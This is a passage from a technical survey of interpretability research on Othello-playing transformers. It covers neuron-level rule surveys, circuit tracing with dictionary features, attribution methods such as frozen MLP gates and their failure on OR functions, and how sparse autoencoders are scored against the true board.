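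Part of their case is that the rules are local. A pattern neuron responds to fixed squares, so a different neuron has to detect the same diagonal one row lower. L1N421 updates the column below A4 and no other. The other part is that many rules are only approximately right. L1N421 also activates in positions where the column doesn't flip, clock neurons can only indicate which moves are likely, and the board readings fluctuate between layers.

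They also argue that this could explain why the network predicts illegal moves, since a short program for Othello would never do so. In 2026 Garg found that the network's top move was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, or 0.06%, but in 1.33% of positions after a pass. Garg also confirms that the input doesn't mark passes. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

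These errors are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Late boards are harder to compute for any method with only eight layers, and passes are also more common late in the game. A missing pass token makes the task harder for an exact algorithm too, which would have to work out from the board that a player had no legal move. The network usually gets this right, given that its top move is still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass.

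Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have a short algorithm as well as the local rules. Readers of their post raised a different objection, that the local rules might themselves be the algorithm, as in the circuits for addition mentioned earlier. One reader proposed using a criterion from complexity theory, whether a short program can generate the whole list of checks.

A short program can find the legal moves, because each of the 960 patterns is defined by a starting square, a direction and a length, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present. A neuron that detects complete patterns with an F1 above 0.99 therefore implements part of the rules of Othello almost exactly. Neurons like L1N421 fit the description "heuristic" much better, because their rules would be wrong in some positions even if the neurons followed them perfectly. The heuristics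 hypothesis therefore has stronger support as an account of how the network builds the board than of how it finds the legal moves.

The architecture may also partly explain why the rules are local. Each neuron has one fixed set of input weights, and the stream has separate directions for each square, so a single neuron can't detect the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. Another reader pointed out that even a general rule would have to run once for every location in a single pass through the network, and might not take less computation than a separate rule for each square. Someone suggested in reply that the network's method may already be close to the best its architecture allows.

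A better test would check whether the network treats equivalent squares alike. The four corners, for example, have equivalent sets of patterns. If the network had learned a general scheme, we might expect the neurons for each corner to divide up these patterns in the same way. Neither survey reports such a comparison.

There is some evidence of shared structure in how the network represents the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, broke the board directions down into one vector for each square, one for each colour and a matrix that combines the two:

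direction for "D4 is mine" ≈ combination of (vector for D4, vector for "mine").

They could recover the ordinary linear probes from these parts, and the geometry of the parts reflected the layout of the board, so the 64 sets of directions are related. This is evidence against the idea that the network learned each square entirely separately. It doesn't contradict the surveys, because neurons with separate rules could still read from and write to a shared format.

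The size of the network may also matter. Othello-GPT has about 17 neurons for every possible pattern, so it has little need to use them efficiently. Lin and colleagues suggested training networks of different sizes, since a smaller one might have to learn a more compact method.

### What the scores leave open

Both surveys rely mainly on correlation, which doesn't show how much the network uses a neuron's output, so both groups also removed neurons to see what changed.

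The standard for matching neurons to rules also makes a large difference. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar looked for neurons that detect flips. Each rule specified a closing disc, a direction and the number of discs to flip, so the rules correspond one to one with the board patterns, as seen just after the move. Maar matched a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't.

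This is a much weaker standard than an F1 of 0.99. A neuron passes with an average difference of 0.2 if its activation is 2 in only a tenth of the positions where the rule applies and zero everywhere else. Most rules matched few or no neurons, but some matched many, especially in later layers. Maar later thought that the threshold should have been stricter. After a test based on these matches failed, Maar called the result mild evidence against individual neurons following interpretable rules, but noted that it covered only one specific set of rules.

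The test may also make the opposite mistake and miss real rules among the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 with an R² of 0.7 or less. More training data would probably not help much, because Singh and colleagues found little improvement beyond 6,000 games in a related set of trees. But each path through the tree can ask only four questions, which is too few for many board patterns. A pattern with k opposing discs has k + 2 conditions, so a path can check all of them only if k is 1 or 2. Of the 960 possible patterns, 532 (55%) are that short. Longer patterns are rarer in actual games, so the limit probably affects the scores less than these counts suggest.

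Other neurons may depend on facts missing from the list, such as the move number, or on many squares at once. Singh and colleagues also point out that the network may spread a computation over a group of neurons, which no tree for a single neuron would find.

Zhang attributes the limit on the trees' scores to superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons, so individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. As evidence, Zhang reports that trees fit many dictionary features almost perfectly in a 6×6 Othello network. This doesn't establish that superposition limits the scores in layer 5 of Othello-GPT, because Zhang used a different network, a different list of facts and F1 instead of R². Scoring neurons and dictionary features from the same layer with the same trees would show how much of the unexplained half is due to superposition.

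## Tracing circuits through dictionary features

If many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Zhang suspects, rules for single neurons will always leave much of the network unexplained. In the 2024 paper *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhengfu He and colleagues at Fudan University studied dictionary features instead of neurons. They broke an Othello network's activations into these features and worked out which earlier features produce each later one.

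They trained their own network, which is much smaller than Li and colleagues'. It has six layers, a stream of 128 numbers, 512 neurons per layer and about 1.2 million parameters. They trained it without dropout to reduce the number of backup components, and it still predicts legal moves 99.5% of the time.

### Why neurons may be the wrong unit

A stream of 128 numbers has at most 128 directions at right angles to one another. In Li and colleagues' network, the probe directions for the board span about 124 dimensions, with two for each playable square and one for each of the four central squares, which are never empty. If the smaller network stores the board in the same way, only about four dimensions remain for the latest move, the flips and the legal moves.

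The network can represent more facts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes some interference between facts, which is least harmful when few facts are active at once. If individual neurons also respond to several facts, a neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of them is present.

Later studies of other networks disagree about how much features improve on neurons. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chess players to rate from 1 to 5 how consistent the activations of individual units were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and neurons 2.05. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are essentially neurons. The neuron surveys also found hundreds of neurons in Li and colleagues' network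 that detect board patterns almost perfectly. That network's stream is four times as wide, so its features may overlap less.

### Training the dictionaries

A dictionary approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of directions,

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each w is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. An encoder computes the strengths:

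w_k = ReLU(e_k · x + b_k),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to minimise

(squared error of the approximation) + α (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …).

The second term makes the dictionary sparse. Suppose x is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two can reproduce x with strengths of 3 and 3, for a penalty of 6α. The third can reproduce it alone with a strength of 4.24, for a penalty of 4.24α. If the network often produces activations like x, training favours a single feature for them. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse approximation.

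The Fudan group considered several places to fit such dictionaries. A single dictionary for the residual stream would fit poorly because activations change so much with depth. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the features before and after a layer would belong to different sets, so researchers couldn't simply subtract them to see what the layer had added. The group also considered fitting dictionaries to the neuron activations in each MLP. Each MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so these dictionaries would be much larger, and some features might have no effect on the MLP's output.

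The group trained dictionaries on the embedding (the code for each move), the output of each attention layer and the output of each MLP. The stream at any point is the sum of these outputs and the position code. Splitting the outputs into features therefore turns the stream into a sum of features with known origins, and direct attribution can work with features as it did with heads and neurons. Each dictionary had 1,024 features for an output of 128 numbers.

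### What each layer writes

L2A474 is feature 474 of layer 2's attention output, and L1M379 is feature 379 of layer 1's MLP output.

The paper labels squares inconsistently. Its text numbers the columns from 1 but lists a feature for e-0, which exists only if they start at 0, and one caption places a line of discs one column too far left. The labels below follow the paper's picture of the board after move 8, with row a at the bottom and columns numbered from 0 to 7. As before, "mine" means the discs of the player about to move and "theirs" means the opponent's, the reverse of the paper's usage.

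| Where | What the features represent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 attention and MLP | The latest move, sometimes with the direction of a flip | L0A53: move on g-3. L0M996: move on a-4 that flips the disc above |
| Layer 1 attention to layer 4 MLP | Who owns a square | L1A626: f-1 is mine. L1M158: e-2 is theirs |
| Layer 5 attention | Empty squares | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| Layer 5 MLP | Legal moves | L5M733: b-3 is legal |

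The boundaries are loose, since features for the latest move also occur in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3. Still, the order is moves first, then ownership, then legality, which matches what probes and neuron surveys suggest for the larger network. The legal-move features come from the last MLP and directly raise the score of their move.

In Li and colleagues' network, a probe can find the empty squares after the heads of layer 0, so it seems odd that they also appear in the dictionary for layer 5's heads. A probe reads everything that has accumulated in the stream, while a dictionary on one output shows only what that layer adds. Layer 5's heads may be writing "c-3 is empty" again, just before the last MLP uses it to find the legal moves.

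To interpret a feature, the researchers collected the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, where it activated most strongly. They plotted what those positions had in common, including the latest move, legal moves, discs, recent flips and game length. For L0A622, the latest move was on f-1 in all 2,048 positions, so they labelled it "move on f-1".

This is good evidence only about the feature's strongest activations. If each of the 60 squares is equally likely to hold the latest move, about 20,000 of the positions follow a move on f-1, ten times as many as the researchers examined. The feature could be off in most of the remaining f-1 positions, or it could respond weakly to something else. The paper reports that the dictionaries contain every type of feature that earlier work had found with probes, but this doesn't establish how many individual squares have their own feature.

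### Three positions, one board feature

Attention is the easiest part to trace, because a head's output is linear once its attention weights are fixed. The researchers take the weights from the actual run and treat them as constants. They do the same with the rescaling factor in layer normalisation. A feature k at position s then contributes

a(t,s) · w_k(s) · (e_Y · O V d_k)

to a later feature Y at position t through one head. The first factor is the head's attention weight, and the second is the strength of feature k. The third measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the direction of k into the direction that Y's encoder looks for. With a weight of 0.4, a strength of 5 and a match of 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. Adding up the contributions over all heads, positions and features gives Y's input, apart from constants and whatever the dictionaries failed to reconstruct.

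The researchers ran the network on one randomly chosen game and traced L2A474, the most active feature in layer 2's attention output. White has just played b-4 at move 8 and flipped c-3. The feature covers six nearby squares (dots mark squares that it doesn't cover):

```
      2 3 4
  e   . . B
  d   W B W
  c   B W .
  b   . . W   ← new disc, not part of the feature
```

Black moves next, so the black discs are "mine" and the white ones "theirs". The three largest contributions come from three different positions in the game:

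| Source | Position | Recorded there | Carried by | Meaning after move 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1M179 | Move 6, White | d-2 is white, theirs | Head 5 | Theirs |
| L1M755 | Move 7, Black | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are black, theirs | Head 2 | Mine |
| L1M379 | Move 8, White | c-3 and d-4 are white, theirs | Head 5 | Theirs |

Head 5 collects information from White's moves and keeps the "mine" and "theirs" labels unchanged. Head 2 reads Black's move, where the black discs were labelled "theirs", and its output contributes to a feature that labels them "mine". These are the two copying rules of the Previous Color Circuit, found here in specific features of a separately trained network. After Black's next move, head 5 would presumably read Black's moves and head 2 would read White's.

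In each row, the named head accounts for 105% to 113% of what layer 2's attention passes on from that source. The shares exceed 100% because the other heads' combined contribution is slightly negative. A single head therefore passes on the information from each source, which makes this circuit unusually easy to read.

But the three sources explain only a small part of L2A474's activation. Most of the remaining contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning as these three, so the diagram shows a sample from a larger group. The network therefore seems to have many features for similar facts, even though the researchers trained it without dropout. Similarly, at least two other neurons had much the same function as the hand-traced neuron L1N421.

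### Where the stripes come from

The formula for attention outputs takes the attention weights as given. To explain why a head reads one position and not another, the researchers apply the same idea to the QK circuit. Before normalisation, a head's score for reading position s from position t is

score(t,s) = Q x(t) · K x(s).

Each x is a sum of features, so multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features, p at position t and q at position s:

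w_p(t) · w_q(s) · (Q d_p · K d_q).

A large positive term means that the head tends to attend from positions with feature p to positions with feature q.

The researchers used this to explain the stripes of head 0 in layer 1. The paper calls it a head that attends to "theirs". In the terms used here it is a mine head, because it reads moves at odd distances. They took one high score, from token 14 to token 13, and listed the feature pairs behind it. At token 13, the main contributors were the position code and the features L0M847 and L0A659, all of which indicate a white move. At token 14 they were the position code and L0A195, which indicate a black move. (The tokens seem to count from 0, so token 13 is the fourteenth move.)

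A simplified version shows how such pairs produce stripes. Let c be +1 at White's moves and −1 at Black's, and let the colour signals add −3 · c(t) · c(s) to the score. This adds +3 when the colours differ and −3 when they match. Normalisation turns scores into weights by taking exponentials, so each move by the other player gets e⁶ (about 400) times the weight of a move by the same player. This ratio doesn't depend on where the discs lie, which would explain why the stripes hardly change between games.

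This method also doesn't account for normalisation. The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If a head's scores for two positions are 5 and 3, the first gets 88% of the attention, just as it would with scores of 2 and 0. The method would attribute most of the first score to a pair of features that adds 3 to both scores, even though that pair doesn't affect the weights. The paper acknowledges that it explains individual scores and not their relative strength. For a striped head, it would be better to compare a score on a stripe with a score between stripes.

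### Freezing the gates in an MLP

An MLP is harder to divide up, because each neuron's curve depends on the whole input at once. GELU and similar curves have the form

activation = z · σ(z), with z = w_in · x.

Here σ(z) acts as a gate, close to 0 when the input is very negative and close to 1 when it is very positive. The researchers fix each gate at the value it had in the actual run. The rest is linear in x, and they can divide it among the input features. They call the result the Approximate Direct Contribution of feature k to output feature Y:

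ADC = e_Y · W_out [ (W_in w_k d_k) ⊙ σ(W_in x) ].

W_in and W_out hold the input and output weights of all the neurons, and ⊙ denotes multiplication neuron by neuron. The first factor in the brackets is the amount feature k alone adds to each neuron's input, while the gates in the second factor depend on all the features.

This example uses two invented neurons with ReLU in place of GELU, so each gate is exactly 0 or 1. Two input features, p and q, are active.

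| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Input from p | 3 | −4 |
| Input from q | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | −2 | 0 |
| Total input | 2 | −3 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on Y per unit of activation | +1 | −2 |

Neuron A adds 2 to Y, and neuron B is off. With the gates frozen, p gets a credit of 3, q gets 1 and the constant gets −2, which add up to the correct total of 2.

We can check these credits by removing each feature and running both neurons again. Without q, neuron A's activation falls to 1 and neuron B stays off, so Y falls by 1, which matches q's credit. Without p, neuron A switches off, but neuron B now has an input of 1 and switches on, which subtracts 2 from Y. Y falls by 4, from 2 to −2, but p's credit was only 3 because it omits p's role in keeping neuron B off. The method finds features that activate helpful neurons but misses features that suppress harmful ones, because the closed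 gate of an inactive neuron multiplies their contribution by zero.

### Three discs in a line

One of the three sources of L2A474 was L1M379, which already registers at move 8 that c-3 has changed colour. The researchers used Approximate Direct Contribution to find out how layer 1's MLP detects this. The three largest contributions come from features in layer 0's attention output, one for each of the last three moves:

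```
White d-2 (move 6) ─┐
Black c-3 (move 7) ─┼→ L1M379: c-3 is now white
White b-4 (move 8) ─┘
```

The three squares lie on a diagonal and are white, black and white. The researchers interpret L1M379 as the output of an AND operation on these facts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes it the same way, but mixes the paper's two sets of labels and lists three squares that aren't in a line.

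Frozen gates work well for an AND. In the crude AND from the first section, three facts each add 2 and a constant subtracts 4. When all three facts are present, each gets a credit of 2, and removing any one of them lowers the activation by the same amount, from 2 to 0.

It is less clear how the colours enter the circuit. The researchers conclude that certain heads in layer 0 supply them, and report that heads 6 and 7 both contribute to one of the three features while head 7 alone produces the other two. Head 7 therefore helps with all three features, and since the moves belong to both players, it isn't reading only one player's moves here. If it were, it could mark the colour just by being active. The position codes might supply the missing information, since they indicate which player made each move.

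These inputs are also limited because layer 0's heads can indicate who placed a disc, but not who owns it now. Black's c-3 was one move old, so White's move 8 was the first that could capture it. But White's d-2 was two moves old, and Black could have captured it at move 7. If so, the three features would look the same, but the line would be black, black, white and c-3 would not flip along it. The traced part of L1M379, like L1N421, therefore follows a rule that fits this position but could fail in others, unless smaller contributions that the researchers didn't describe correct it.

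### When a constant gets the credit

The frozen gates can fail completely on an OR. Suppose a and b are facts with values 0 or 1, and the network computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

The result is 1 if either fact is true, or both. The neuron in this formula is active only when neither is.

| a | b | Neuron's input | c | Credit for a and b | Effect of removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
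| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | c falls to 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Whenever c is 1, the neuron's activation is zero, so all the credit goes to the constant and none to a or b. Removing a feature and recomputing correctly identifies a in the second row, but this method also fails when both facts are true, because either one is enough on its own.

The researchers suspect that a neuron of this kind explains their results for L4M319. The method attributed this feature mostly to constant terms in the dictionaries for layer 3's MLP and layer 4's attention output, which carry no information about the board. The researchers did not confirm this explanation by finding the neuron.

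ORs are common in Othello, since a move is legal if any of its board patterns is present, and a disc flips if the new disc captures it in any direction. The network can also build an OR by adding up neurons that each detect one case, and freezing the gates causes no problem in that case. The paper doesn't estimate how often the method fails, which depends on how the network implements its ORs.

### How far the evidence goes

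The researchers compared Approximate Direct Contribution with direct patching, which removes one input feature and recomputes only the MLP in question. In each of 10 games, they took the three most active features in each of the six MLPs, 180 features in all, and used both methods to list the five most important inputs to each feature. They divided the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one, and this ratio averaged 0.68. Two lists that share four of their five inputs would score 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically disagreed about one input in five.

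That is fairly good agreement for a method that doesn't rerun anything with altered activations. But the comparison covers only the most active features, where open gates are likely to matter most, and it checks only which inputs make the list. Direct patching also stops at the MLP's output. The paper doesn't remove the features in its three circuits to see whether the board or the predicted moves change. Zhang later ran that kind of test on simpler features, by swapping two move detectors in a 6×6 network.

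A more basic problem is that the dictionaries are not very sparse. About 75% of the features never activated in 50,000 inputs, leaving roughly 256 live features for each output. Anthropic puts the average number active at once between about 60 and 100, which would be a quarter to two-fifths of the live ones. In the later MLPs, the number sometimes approaches 128, the full width of the stream. Any 128 independent directions can describe every activation of that size, whether or not the network uses them, so the dictionaries' near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that their features are the ones the network uses.

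The Fudan group thinks its dictionaries are dense partly because it set the sparsity penalty α too low and partly because of Othello itself. Every square always has a state, and more features become active as the board fills up. Superposition is also less likely to work cleanly under these conditions. In Anthropic's experience, the weaker activations of features in dictionaries this dense tend to mix several meanings. Anthropic suggested repeating the work with sparser dictionaries, which might make the circuits clearer and better at predicting the effects of ablations.

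Complete circuits are also unwieldy because so many features are active. Each position has about 1,000 active features across all the outputs, so a single attention score can have a million feature pairs. The paper presents a few cases with clean structures, selected from a small number of inputs, and doesn't claim to explain the network in general. Its circuits show that the network can compute a flip or a copied colour in this way, but not how often it does.

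### What later methods changed

The group itself soon replaced the frozen gates. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, substituted a transcoder for each MLP of GPT-2 Small, a language model. With frozen gates, the link between two features changes from one input to the next, because every active feature affects the gates. In a transcoder, feature k adds

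w_k · (e_Y · d_k)

to the input of feature Y, and the part in brackets is the same for every input. If a strong contributor to Y appears in a new position, we can expect Y to activate there too, unless other features oppose it. For Othello, this would make it easier to tell whether a circuit found in one game applies to others.

The approximation now lies in the transcoder, which reproduces the MLP's output imperfectly. Ge and colleagues represent what the dictionaries miss as separate error nodes that have no interpretation. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, extended the approach with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

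Attention changed more slowly. The case of heads 6 and 7 producing one Othello feature together suggested that heads, like neurons, may not be the natural unit. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, therefore replaced each attention layer with thousands of smaller heads, of which only a few are active at each position. They call the method Lorsa. Each small head writes along a single direction, with strength

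z(t) = Σ a(t,s) · (v · x(s)), summed over positions s,

where v is the one direction that it reads. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 12 heads per layer, they trained about 6,000 of these for each layer and allowed 64 to be active at a time. About a quarter of the units they learned were spread over several of the original heads. The clean division of labour in L2A474, with one head for each source, may therefore be untypical, at least of language models.

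OpenMOSS, the Fudan group's team, combined both replacements in February 2026, according to the news page of its software library, *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the combined method for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each small attention head in a circuit, it lists the pairs of features that contribute most to where the head attends, much as the 2024 paper did by hand for one head of the Othello network.

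Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same split into feature pairs to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested the results by intervention. In one prompt, the model has to complete a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the name given earlier. A feature for names of aunts and uncles drew certain heads to "Sally". When the researchers removed this feature from those heads' QK circuits only, the model predicted other common names for aunts. The Othello paper includes no such test of its explanation of the stripes, although a simple one would be to reverse the colour features at one position and see whether the stripes shift.

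Kamath and colleagues also trained their dictionaries on the residual stream at each layer, which the Fudan group had argued against. They did so because errors from dictionaries fitted to separate outputs built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the results. This choice meant giving up constant links through the MLPs. Which approach suits Othello better probably depends on how large those errors become with dictionaries sparser than the ones from 2024.

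Competition between positions is still only partly explained. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, but they must inspect the pairs manually to find the ones that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) adds a way to measure how much of each score the identified features leave unexplained, though it too works with scores before normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes replacement models that still hold attention fixed. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors for each prompt, then add error corrections so that the activations match the original model's exactly.

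Researchers now measure how complete a traced circuit is. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a replacement score, which is the fraction of the input tokens' influence on a prediction that passes only through features, never through an error node. It averages this score over 100 prompts. The Othello circuits have no comparable figure.

By 2026, the group no longer avoided interventions. In their chess study, Lin and colleagues combined transcoders with Lorsa and chose the features in each circuit by changing them and measuring the effect on the predicted move. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three attention features in different layers carry the bishop's control of h7. When the researchers cut the link from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice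 each feature's contribution reduced it to 0.7%, but that pushes the activations further than simple removal would, possibly into a range that the network rarely produces itself, a problem the 2024 method was meant to avoid.

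## Dictionary features scored against the true board

The Fudan group labelled its features by looking at the positions where they activated most strongly, which doesn't show how much of the board a whole dictionary captures. Othello allows a stricter test because replaying the moves gives the true state of every square. Researchers can list the facts that probes read from the network, such as "D3 is mine", and check how many of them a dictionary captures. Two studies from 2024 did this and got results that seem to conflict, mainly because they used different standards for counting a fact as captured. One found features for only 9 of 180 facts, while the other rebuilt the board from its features with an F1 of 0.95.

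### Nine facts out of 180

An experiment from early 2024 used a network with the same shape as Li and colleagues' but much less training. The network predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and linear probes on its layer 6 got 10% of the squares wrong. The experiment used AUROC to grade probes and features. AUROC is the chance that a random position where a fact about the board is true gets a higher score than a random position where it is false, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the 192 facts (64 squares with three states each). The other 12 concern the four central squares.

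The experimenter then trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the same layer, and counted a fact about the board as found if any single feature had an AUROC above 0.9 for it. Nine facts passed, all about empty squares. The best feature for ownership reached only 0.86, and it was for a corner square. Discs in corners never flip, so you can tell who owns them from the move list alone.

Using an earlier layer and separate weights for the encoder and the feature directions raised the count to 33. A follow-up in June 2024 tried other ways of enforcing sparsity on layer 3 of the same network. The usual penalty gave 29 facts, compared with one when there was no penalty. The best alternative, which kept roughly the 70 strongest activations and shrank the rest to nearly zero, gave 45. Sparsity helps isolate single squares, but even the best method missed three-quarters of the facts.

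The poorly trained network is probably not the main reason. Another group reported very similar results for layer 6 of Li and colleagues' own network, although it did not write them up.

Some features that failed the test were still easy to interpret. One was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and less active when E2 to E6 were. A sparsity penalty favours features like this, because representing a common row of discs with one active feature adds less to the penalty than using five.

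### Coverage and reconstruction

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) proposed two scores, one of which gives credit to features that combine several squares. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each, on the sixth layer of Li and colleagues' network (layer 5 in this report). Their list of board facts has 128 entries, "mine" and "theirs" for each of the 64 squares, and none for "empty".

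Both scores first turn each feature into an on/off signal. A feature is on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its highest observed value, and the researchers try values of t from 0 to 0.9. Coverage is then

coverage = average over all facts of (the best F1 that any single feature achieves for that fact).

Reconstruction uses all the features together. The researchers label each feature with every fact that is true in at least 95% of the positions where the feature is on. To rebuild a board, they collect the labels of all the features that are on, and they compare the result with the true board using F1. These are the best results for Othello:

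| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network shows that a large dictionary can't rebuild the board from arbitrary activations. But the probes still do better than the dictionaries, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries miss some of the information in the network.

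### Why the verdicts differ

The same dictionary can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, suppose D3 is "mine" in 100 positions, and four features are each on in a different 25 of them. One might be on when D3 and D4 are both "mine", another when D3 and C3 both are, and so on. None is ever on when D3 is not "mine".

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best single feature | 0.25 + 0.75 / 2 | 0.625, so not found |
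| Coverage | 2 × 25 / (2 × 25 + 75) | 0.40 |
| Reconstruction | The four features cover all 100 positions | 1.00 |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between their two scores to the many features that reliably indicate a configuration of several squares but are off in most positions where only one of those squares matches. A dictionary can therefore represent nearly the whole board without a feature for each square.

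The later dictionaries also had up to eight times as many features, far more training data and a better network to learn from. The choice of facts, however, favored the early experiment. All nine facts in that experiment were about empty squares, so by its own criterion it would have found none of the facts on the list of 128.

It is unclear whether coverage or reconstruction matters more. Coverage measures whether a single feature represents a given square, which researchers would want for editing that square or tracing a circuit's inputs. Reconstruction shows only that the board information is present and that simple labels can recover it. If the network mostly uses combinations of squares, low coverage would not be a flaw in the dictionary.

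### A ceiling on coverage

The published coverage scores may be too low. In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics* reported that the scoring code divides by 192 facts, although only the 128 facts about "mine" and "theirs" can add to the score. Coverage for Othello therefore can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the 0.52 in the table came from the same code, correcting it gives 0.78, and the random network's 0.27 becomes 0.41.

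A rough check supports the correction. Averaged over a game, a square is "mine" in about a quarter of positions. A feature that was always on would therefore have an F1 of 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4 for that fact, even though it carries no information about the board. The random network's corrected score is close to 0.4, and its published score is well below it. This isn't proof, because a dictionary doesn't have to contain such a feature. The probes' score of 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must have come from a different calculation. The correction shrinks the gap between dictionaries and probes from 0.47 to 0.21.

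*From States to Dynamics* also compares eight sparse autoencoder designs on layer 5 of Li and colleagues' network, five of them using dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues released. For a fair comparison, it uses versions with similar numbers of active features, about 219 on average. Their reconstruction scores range from 0.464 to 0.938.

The choice of design may matter less when each design runs at its best setting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same two scores to a chess network of the same width and found little difference between the best results of several designs. Those results tended to occur with fewer than 150 active features, and the paper's own design got worse above that. The Othello comparison used 219 active features for a stream of 512 numbers, so it may partly measure how well each design works when many features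 are active.

Besides reading the board, dictionaries can help detect illegal moves in a game record. *From States to Dynamics* looks for these moves by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Illegal moves tend to produce unusually small shifts, perhaps because many of them flip no discs. The method's AUROC is 0.68 when the shift is measured in the raw stream. It rises to about 0.75 with the features of the best dictionary, a gated autoencoder, which decides separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is.

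### Stable discs or filled corners

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for features that track disc stability, a more strategic property. A disc is stable if nobody can flip it for the rest of the game. They trained their own eight-layer network on random games, fitted sparse autoencoders to each layer and worked out which discs were stable in 104,000 positions. A feature counted as tracking a square's stability if its AUROC was above 0.8. Most of these features were in layers 1 to 3 (2 to 4 in the paper's numbering), and one of them met the threshold for 26 squares.

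This is a low threshold for a rare fact. Suppose a disc is stable in 10% of positions, and a feature is on in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. Its AUROC is 0.8, but more than two-thirds of its activations are false positives.

The best-scoring features may only detect filled corners. Every square in the paper's lists of top results is on the edge of the board. One feature in layer 1 has an AUROC of 0.95 for a corner, then 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 for the next five squares along the edge. We would expect this pattern from a feature that only detects a corner disc. A corner disc is always stable, and under the paper's rules, other edge discs generally count as stable only if an unbroken row of discs connects them to a corner.

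These rules also ignore colour. Suppose White has a disc on A1, Black has one on A2, and A3 is empty. The rules label A2 as stable because it is next to a corner disc, but White can play A3 and flip it. The labels are therefore closer to "this edge is filled from the corner" than to real stability. Du and colleagues found that their features varied between two training runs, and they suggest that what looks like stability may be a mixture of simpler facts about edges and corners.

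They also conclude that sparse autoencoders reveal more distinct features than linear probes do, but their evidence doesn't compare the two directly. They mapped the squares that the autoencoders' best features classified, whereas for the probes they counted the neurons whose weights resembled the "mine" directions. A scattered map of those neurons is weak evidence about the probe itself, which finds a separate direction for every square.

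### Dictionaries trained to preserve the moves

The studies so far started from a list of facts and looked for matching features. In 2026, Zhang instead started from each feature and looked for a rule that predicts when it is on. The network has six layers and a stream of 128 numbers, and it predicts moves on a 6×6 board. When Zhang takes as many of its top predictions as there are legal moves, 99.62% of them are legal.

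Zhang trained a transcoder for each layer's MLP and a sparse autoencoder for the stream after each layer, all with 8,192 features. They use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ:

h = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here z is the encoder's output for the feature and h is the feature's strength. The number of active features can therefore vary, from about 15 in simple positions to 40 in complicated ones. In early tests, a design with a fixed number of active features was much harder to interpret, because it had to activate the same number of features even in positions that contain little information.

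During training, the dictionary's output replaces the original activation while the rest of the network stays frozen. Training minimises

(error in predicting the next move) + λ × (number of active features).

Accuracy stays within 0.33 percentage points of the original with any one of the twelve dictionaries in place. Zhang argues that any unexplained features must therefore reflect the network's own representations and not poor training.

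This doesn't follow, because the formula has no term for matching the original activation. A dictionary could output a quite different vector that leads to the same predicted moves. The risk is greatest after layer 5, where only the final move scores depend on the output. The thesis measures how well the dictionaries preserve predictions but not how closely they reproduce the activations, so its results don't rule this out.

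Zhang found that changing the penalty coefficient λ also made almost no difference, because the optimiser rescales the updates to the thresholds. Training, rather than the choice of λ, therefore determined how many features were active in each layer.
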